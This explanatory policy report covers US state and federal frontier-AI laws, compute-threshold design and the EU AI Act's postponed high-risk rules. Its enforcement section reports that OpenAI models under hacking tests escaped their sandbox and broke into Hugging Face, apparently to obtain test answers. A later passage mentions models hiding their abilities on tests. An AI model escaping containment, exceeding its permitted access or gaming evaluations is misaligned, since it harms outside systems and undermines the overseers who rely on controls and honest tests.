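State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, and be able to shut a model down. The attorney general could have sued over a breach of any provision, according to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*. To keep the law current, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027,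 according to the bill summary on Legiplex, a legislative tracking service.

Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). He then convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 recommended letting companies design their own safety practices, while making them disclose those practices and giving the state ways to check.

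SB 53 started in January 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded it to carry out the experts' recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it 82 days later, while the federal Bureau of Industry and Security had taken 317 days just to publish a draft of its reporting rule. But the signing came after nearly 20 months of work that began with SB 1047 and included a full legislative fight and an expert inquiry.

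Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53, which he signed, because it also covers only models above a compute threshold. SB 53 differs in how much it demands of those models' developers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the technology industry's lobbying weakened the bill.

### What SB 53 requires

The heavier duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a company must:

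- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

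The summaries on internal use cover a period that Europe's code leaves largely unsupervised, because California's schedule doesn't depend on a model's release.

SB 53 requires a company to follow a framework that it wrote itself, and sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For the smallest company with these duties, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

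The law bars developers from punishing staff who warn of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only employees whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). A sales engineer who came across an alarming test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking and so is little help if the danger is legal.

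### The first year of enforcement

In February 2026, about six weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A court deciding the question would have to interpret commitments that OpenAI wrote itself.

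A more serious case followed in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, when the models escaped from an isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to find the test answers. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own work.

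State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines using a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law's remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in tests designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED reads this exception as covering OpenAI's test, but the text is less clear, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even if the exception did not apply, the behaviour would have counted only if it also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

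California therefore had a rule in force six months before the attack, but the rule did not fit what happened. Attorney General Rob Bonta responded with older laws. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance, the latter under a provision from 1872. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

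Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit seeks court orders to stop these practices and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair-competition law. The suit also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27 incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the figures are right, regulators missed most of what they would want to know because companies had to report only deaths, injuries and catastrophes. No penalty under SB 53 itself had become public by early December 2026.

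### Yearly advice on definitions

SB 53 has a weak procedure for updating its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider, among other things, whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. Earlier drafts let the attorney general change these definitions directly, but the final law leaves the decision to the legislature (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

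Nobody has yet used this procedure to change a definition. In August 2026, the state's register listed a deadline but no filing for the first report, the California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. An ordinary California bill takes effect the following January. If the department recommends a change on 1 January 2027 and legislators act as quickly as they did on SB 53, the new definition would apply from January 2028, two years after the law did.

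The department's list also leaves out "critical safety incident", the definition that failed in July. Legislators can still amend that definition, but no agency is responsible for telling them when to. Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill with stronger guardrails and "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

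### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed after legislators agreed to amend the act, and they passed the amendments in March 2026.

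The amendments brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours. It also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office can add detail without a new statute, which may keep the law current for longer than SB 53.

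Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that went further. It is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The strictest duties, the audits and safety frameworks, become compulsory only in January 2028, a year and a half after the law was signed.

### Washington tries to stop the states

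Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws before SB 53 was finalised. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most such laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The administration was concerned that some state rules were overly burdensome, ideologically biased or bad for American leadership in AI, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states, directed officials to review state AI laws and threatened to restrict some states' federal broadband money, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a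 National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

None of this could cancel a state statute. Under the US Constitution, state law gives way to the Constitution itself, federal statutes and treaties, but not to an executive order. Preempting a state law takes an act of Congress, or a rule from an agency that Congress has empowered to displace state law on the subject. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Officials who want to withhold grants also need a statute that lets them attach such a condition.

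The privacy group EPIC maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents, but federal agencies do override state rules in fields such as telecommunications, where Congress has given them the power. Its claim holds for AI only if no existing statute gives an agency similar power.

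### The Colorado case

The first state AI law that the Justice Department intervened against dealt with discrimination, not frontier safety. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, requires companies that develop or use AI for decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing to disclose information and reduce the risk of discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026).

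The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument would be little help against SB 53, which concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and does not address race or sex.

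The lawsuit had an effect even without a final judgment. A federal court paused enforcement, and a compromise bill in Colorado removed the compulsory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start date from 30 June 2026 to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Legislators had already postponed the law once before xAI sued, which shows that a state can take years to apply a law even if it can pass one within months.

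### A preemption bill that offered something in return

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the draft would have preempted only such laws, which would include much of SB 53.

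Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Auditors would have examined OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The main federal proposals of that autumn, including a new one from Trahan, left stronger state laws in place.

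### A patchwork or nothing

The case for preemption starts from how companies sell AI. A developer trains one model and offers it across the country, and it can't easily run one safety process for Illinois and another for Texas. The strictest large state can therefore set policy for everyone, including people who have no vote there. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer can hardly avoid all three. If one of them makes a mistake, it may affect the whole country, as happened with California's flammability rule for furniture.

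Supporters of preemption also point out that biological weapons and cyberattacks are matters of national security. The federal government has classified intelligence and its own model testers, which state emergency offices lack. Each new state law adds deadlines, definitions and audits that a company's lawyers have to reconcile.

The complaint about cost is weak against frontier safety laws. Their main duties apply only to a handful of companies with large revenues, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized". A company that can report an incident within 72 hours can also meet a 15-day deadline. The complaint is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which cover employers, banks and their suppliers. The democratic objection is harder to answer, and harmonisation strengthens it, because the more closely the three states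 agree, the more their laws work as a national standard that Congress never voted on.

Defenders of the state laws reply that the alternative so far has been no binding US safety rules for frontier developers. Voluntary promises are a poor substitute because companies can drop them. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework, but it must do so publicly and give reasons.

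State laws also produce evidence that Congress can use. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 eases the choice between acting too early and acting too late, because its reports can show which risks are real and which safeguards work. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California learned in 2026 that its definition of an incident was too narrow, which it could not have done if the moratorium had passed in 2025.

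This makes a strong case against preemption without a replacement, which the House passed in 2025. The case is weaker against the June 2026 draft, because its twice-yearly audits would have been a tougher check on developers than anything in SB 53. The draft's danger was its three-year freeze. A developer releasing a flagship model every two and a half months could release 14 in that time, and only Congress could fix the federal audits if they proved inadequate. California's legislators had already allowed for a federal replacement. SB 53 gives way to federal preemption, and the state may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

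## Compute thresholds and how they age, 2023 to 2026

Every law on frontier AI has to specify which models it covers. Biden's order, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all do this partly by setting a threshold for training compute, measured in operations. Most of their duties for advanced models apply only above that threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Legislators were worried about dangerous capabilities, but they set thresholds on training compute because developers plan it before there is a model to test. Regulators can also check the compute figure, even if experts disagree about how dangerous the model is.

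Compute also used to be a good guide to capability. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and other researchers published "scaling laws" for language models, showing that prediction errors fall smoothly as training compute grows. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that thresholds rely on these laws. Regulators use compute to identify potentially dangerous models, then require evaluations, reports and incident monitoring for them.

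Researchers had identified drawbacks of compute thresholds by 2024. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and its training compute as a worse one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites the researcher Sara Hooker's objection that such thresholds may soon be obsolete.

### How to estimate training compute

In a dense model, every parameter helps to process every token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it reads. The usual estimate for a dense model is:

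training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

For example, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 operations. That is just under the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, and another 400 billion tokens would take it over. Meta reports that the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

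Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A regulator who doesn't know a model's size can estimate compute from the hardware instead. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and might achieve 40% of that in training. Ten thousand of them would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days. Renting the chips at $2 each per hour, the run would cost about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 would cost about $140 million.

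### What each law counts

| Law | Threshold | Which operations count | What passing it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Those used to train the model, with no mention of later fine-tuning | The developer had to report to the government, until Commerce set other criteria |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | The original training and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The model is a "frontier model" |
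| RAISE Act | 10^26 | Largely as in California | The model is a "frontier model" |
| AI Act | 10^25 | All training up to release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | The law presumes that the model carries systemic risk |

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers. Developers now spend a lot of compute on both, so it matters whether a law counts that compute. A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is a frontier model under California law. Under Biden's order, a company could have argued that only the first figure counted.

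Governments have used other compute thresholds for narrower purposes. Biden's order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, and the AI diffusion rule controlled exports of the weights of some models trained with 10^26 operations or more. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidance that treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, speech, images or video. Under the same guidance, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the changes use more than a third of the original compute.

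The European and American thresholds also have different legal effects. Under the AI Act, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Passing 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model has such capabilities. The developer can try to rebut it by showing that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, but the Commission can reject the argument. In California the number is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model's capability or danger does not affect whether it qualifies. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations would fall below the threshold even if it were dangerous.

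Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest model when governments were choosing these thresholds in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold would therefore have covered it, while Biden's was meant for its successors. That plan was reasonable at the time, because with compute growing fourfold a year, a model would have passed 10^26 about 14 months after GPT-4. But in February 2025, nearly two years after GPT-4's release, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported no known model above 10^26.

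### A sixfold gain in efficiency each year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. It combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. It then assumed that a model's capability is k × log(compute) + b, where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the training method.

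To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, because such models share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

In two years that makes a factor of 36. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 two years from now, well below even the European threshold. The result depends heavily on the rate:

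| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over two years | Compute that then matches today's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (earlier estimates) | 9× | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6× (central estimate) | 36× | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 20× (from Llama 3.1 alone) | 400× | 2.5 × 10^23 |

Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves by anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold a year, a range that is wide mostly because k is so uncertain. The two older Llama families imply gains of four- and fivefold, and they doubt the much higher figure from Llama 3.1. They also assume that efficiency improves equally for small and large training runs, but lack the data to check this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a rate of threefold a year, and even at that rate a threshold loses most of its meaning within two years.

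Training also gets cheaper because chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in operations per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, this would cut the cost of a given capability about 60-fold in two years, from $140 million to a little over $2 million.

The sixfold rate may also be out of date. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so these data don't give a new efficiency rate, but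 they make it risky to assume that the old one still holds.

### Distillation and thinking time

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can give it much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the compute used in the final training run is too poor a guide to where the models' capability came from, a problem shared by legislators who rely on that figure.

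The AI Act partly deals with this by counting the operations that generate synthetic data, but it doesn't mention the training of the larger model that produces the data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

Compute used when people run a model doesn't count towards any of these thresholds, even if a user lets a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 work for longer, or runs many copies and keeps the best result. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. California and the EU do count the compute used in the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason.

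### Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, gave the strongest evidence yet that the American threshold of 10^26 operations is out of date. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. He also wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

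If training compute had kept growing fourfold a year from GPT-4's level, a frontier model of September 2026 would have taken about 2.6 × 10^27 operations to train, more than 25 times as many as most of these Claude models.

McCandlish clarified in a post cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Anthropic therefore didn't get below 10^26 by leaving them out. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26. For the smaller Opus 4 models, Nesov guesses about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 7.3 × 10^25 operations by the formula.

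Other developers may need more compute for the same result. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but it can't see their data, which most laboratories keep secret. Still, one leading company is enough to show that a developer can reach the frontier below the threshold, and its competitors have a strong incentive to learn how.

### What this means for each law

If Biden's order had stayed in force, it would have lost much of its value, because most of Anthropic's models would have been below its main threshold. However, the Commerce Department had to update the criteria regularly and might have lowered the threshold by 2026.

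If Anthropic has trained, or started to train, even one model above 10^26, SB 53 still covers the company, and its framework and reports on internal use remain compulsory. But the duty to publish a summary of risk assessments applies to each new frontier model, so Anthropic could release most of its 2026 models without publishing a summary. A company whose models all stay below the threshold has no duties under the law, however capable those models are.

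California's law could still cover some of these models because it adds the compute used for a developer's later changes to that of the original training. A model that starts at 5 × 10^25 and gets two updates of 3 × 10^25 each ends up at 1.1 × 10^26. Developers and the state may disagree about when an update becomes a new model with a fresh count. New York's duties start in January 2027 with the same threshold, so they may miss many of the strongest models from the first day.

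McCandlish says that relying on this threshold alone also kept the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. California officials instead cited the law's narrow definition of an incident. Fixing only one of these gaps might not cover the next attack.

The AI Act is in a better position because its threshold, 10^25 operations, is ten times lower, and because a model with high-impact capabilities falls under the stricter duties even below that threshold. Its developer must still notify the Commission. In practice, though, the compute threshold is much easier to enforce than the definition of high-impact capabilities. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the tenfold margin lasts about 15 months, so by early 2028 a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today without reaching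 the EU's threshold.

In June 2026, 凤凰网 reports, Anthropic proposed that American law use the lower threshold, 10^25, for large developers. It had earlier supported 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden them. But the same 15 months apply here, and a legislature that took as long with the change as California took with SB 53 would use up 12 of them before the new threshold applied.

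David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, objects that 10^25 is no longer the frontier. In October 2026 he warned that a bill with this threshold, which he said Anthropic had written, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about the trend, since a well-funded start-up can already afford a $14 million training run and next year will be able to afford a larger one. But legislators can protect start-ups with a revenue test, as California did, without exempting large companies' strongest models.

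### How the EU can change its threshold

The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires it to adopt delegated acts adjusting the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Once the Commission adopts a change, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A new threshold could therefore apply within months.

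Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Dozens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP, including many that were no longer near the frontier. The Commission's official text of the Act still used that number in late July, days before its enforcement powers began.

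It is also unclear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Raising it to 10^26 would spare the AI Office from supervising dozens of ordinary models, but most of the Claude models of 2026 would no longer fall under the presumption. Lowering it would cover efficient models but also many harmless ones. The answer depends partly on what the threshold is for. If regulators want to cover only the leaders, they have to raise it as the leaders use more compute, but if they are worried about a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, they have to lower it as models with that ability take less compute to train.

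Designation avoids this problem by dealing with one model at a time. The Commission can classify a model as carrying systemic risk, whatever its compute, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
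- its reach, including how many people and businesses use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access.

The Commission can start this process itself. A scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt it by sending a "qualified alert" about a model it thinks belongs in the class. A developer can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision.

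By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have announced a designation below the threshold or an alert from the panel. The power is most useful for an efficient model whose developer hasn't notified the Commission, but officials also know least about such models. Noticing one, testing it and building a case that can survive a legal challenge is a lot of work for a small office.

### Capability, company size and spending

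A law could instead apply to models that pass a capability test, as an American order of June 2026 does with a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Capability tracks risk much more closely than compute does. The main drawback is delay, because testers must wait for a trained model and then need weeks to examine it. A model may also hide its abilities, and a developer can train it to do badly on a known test. Ho and colleagues also note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, after which they no longer distinguish between strong models.

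A combined score like theirs would let a legal threshold move with the frontier. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. A law could cover every model within 0.2 units of the leader, which is about four months of progress, without the number ever needing to be amended. But a single score hides special strengths. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one involving images. A model built for biology could be dangerous despite a low overall score.

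Company size is much easier to establish because revenue is in a company's accounts. Revenue also doesn't change when somebody invents a better training method, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. But a laboratory can build a powerful model before it has sold anything. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies that have over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations, so a company can avoid them by staying below either number. A regulator also can't use revenue to decide which of a company's models to examine.

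California's vetoed SB 1047 used spending as well as compute, and covered new models only if their training cost more than $100 million. A threshold based on the cost of one training run ages even faster than a compute threshold, because falling chip prices add to the effect of better algorithms. A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research would last longer, and would include the failed experiments, synthetic data and larger "teacher" models that a measure of one training run can miss. But it would create disputes over accounting, since a company decides which salaries and chips to call AI research. It might also cover a large firm that spends heavily on AI for advertising but builds nothing near the frontier.

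Pretraining loss is another candidate, because developers can measure it before a model is finished and use it to forecast the model's strength. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful or dangerous. Regulators also couldn't compare OpenAI's figures with another company's unless both measured loss on the same text. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. These measures would reveal danger inside a company before it released a model, but a regulator would need the company's internal records to verify them.

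*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and can't replace one another. Compute works best as a first filter, with capability tests used to decide which models need stricter safeguards. The most serious failure is for the filter to miss a dangerous model, because nobody then has a duty to test it. The Commission can deal with such a model by designating it. California has no equivalent power, and Ziosi and colleagues list which companies SB 53 should cover among the choices the state has to make as it implements the law.

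## The EU postpones its high-risk rules, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them by 12 to 16 months. The compute threshold is becoming outdated because models have changed, but the problem with the high-risk rules was that the EU had not finished writing the standards and guidance, or setting up the authorities, that companies needed to comply.

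### What was missing

| What companies needed | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | April 2025, later August 2026 | One of the first took effect on 14 October 2026 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Legislators still cited delays in July 2026 |

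The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but leaves the methods for testing and documenting this to technical standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards in May 2023 and gave them until April 2025, according to the Council of the EU. Negotiators did not agree on the law until December 2023, so the standards committee began work while the text was still changing. In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission set a new deadline of August 2026, the same month the duties were to begin. Even if the committee had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

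In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed on a shortcut, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. National members normally comment on a draft and later vote formally on the revised text. Under the shortcut, the committee skips the formal vote if the first round goes well, and deals with the comments in the next version. Companies get a standard sooner, but it may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The following month, the Commission was still pressing the committee for its "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

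A standard on quality management, which covers how a company organises its compliance work, passed its approval stage on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It took effect on 14 October, ten weeks after the duties were originally due to start, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. But a company that follows a new standard is presumed to comply only once the European Commission has checked the standard against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

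The Commission's own guidelines were also late. It published its draft on which systems count as high-risk three and a half months after the Act's deadline, and only 75 days before the duties were to begin. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), its proposal to amend the Act, lists a dozen sets of guidelines that it was still preparing in November 2025, on subjects from incident reports to companies' responsibilities along the supply chain. The Commission also blamed delays in designating national authorities and the bodies that assess products. In a country with no authority, companies would have had duties but no regulator to advise them or enforce the rules.

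### The Digital Omnibus on AI

An omnibus is a bill that changes several laws at once. The Commission presented this one on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would apply after a transition period, which would begin once the Commission judged that enough standards or other support existed. The duties would apply by a fixed final date in any case.

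Parliament and the Council dropped this mechanism and used the final dates. Under the Commission's version, companies would have learned the starting date only months ahead. The standards committee, whose members come largely from industry, would also have gained some influence over when the law began. Fixed dates avoid both problems. But if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

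| Step | Date | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Omnibus | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Parliament adopts its amendments | 26 March 2026 | 127 |
| Parliament and Council reach a political agreement | 7 May 2026 | 169 |
| Parliament approves the agreed text | 16 June 2026 | 209 |
| Council adopts it | 29 June 2026 | 222 |
| Official Journal publishes it | 24 July 2026 | 247 |
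| It enters into force | 27 July 2026 | 250 |

Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The EU took 222 days from proposal to adoption to amend the AI Act, while California took 265 days from introduction to signature to pass SB 53. The approaching deadline helped, because without an agreement the duties would have applied in August. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release that the EU's diplomatic service republished, describes the new dates as the part of the package that legislators treated with "utmost priority".

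The speed did little to help companies plan. From November to May, they could not be sure whether their duties would begin in three months or in nineteen. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, which others had avoided by guessing correctly that they could wait.

The new law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-screening software, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. It does not change the dates for general-purpose models.

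The postponement will affect some products for much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes its design. The Omnibus confirms that the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including units sold later. A company that launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the new requirements. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption. But authorities and companies may disagree about whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

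The Omnibus made several other changes:

- The AI Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities keep some areas, including law enforcement and finance.
- Machinery leaves the Act's direct scope. The Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.
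- Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure any particular level. The Commission had proposed removing the duty from companies altogether.
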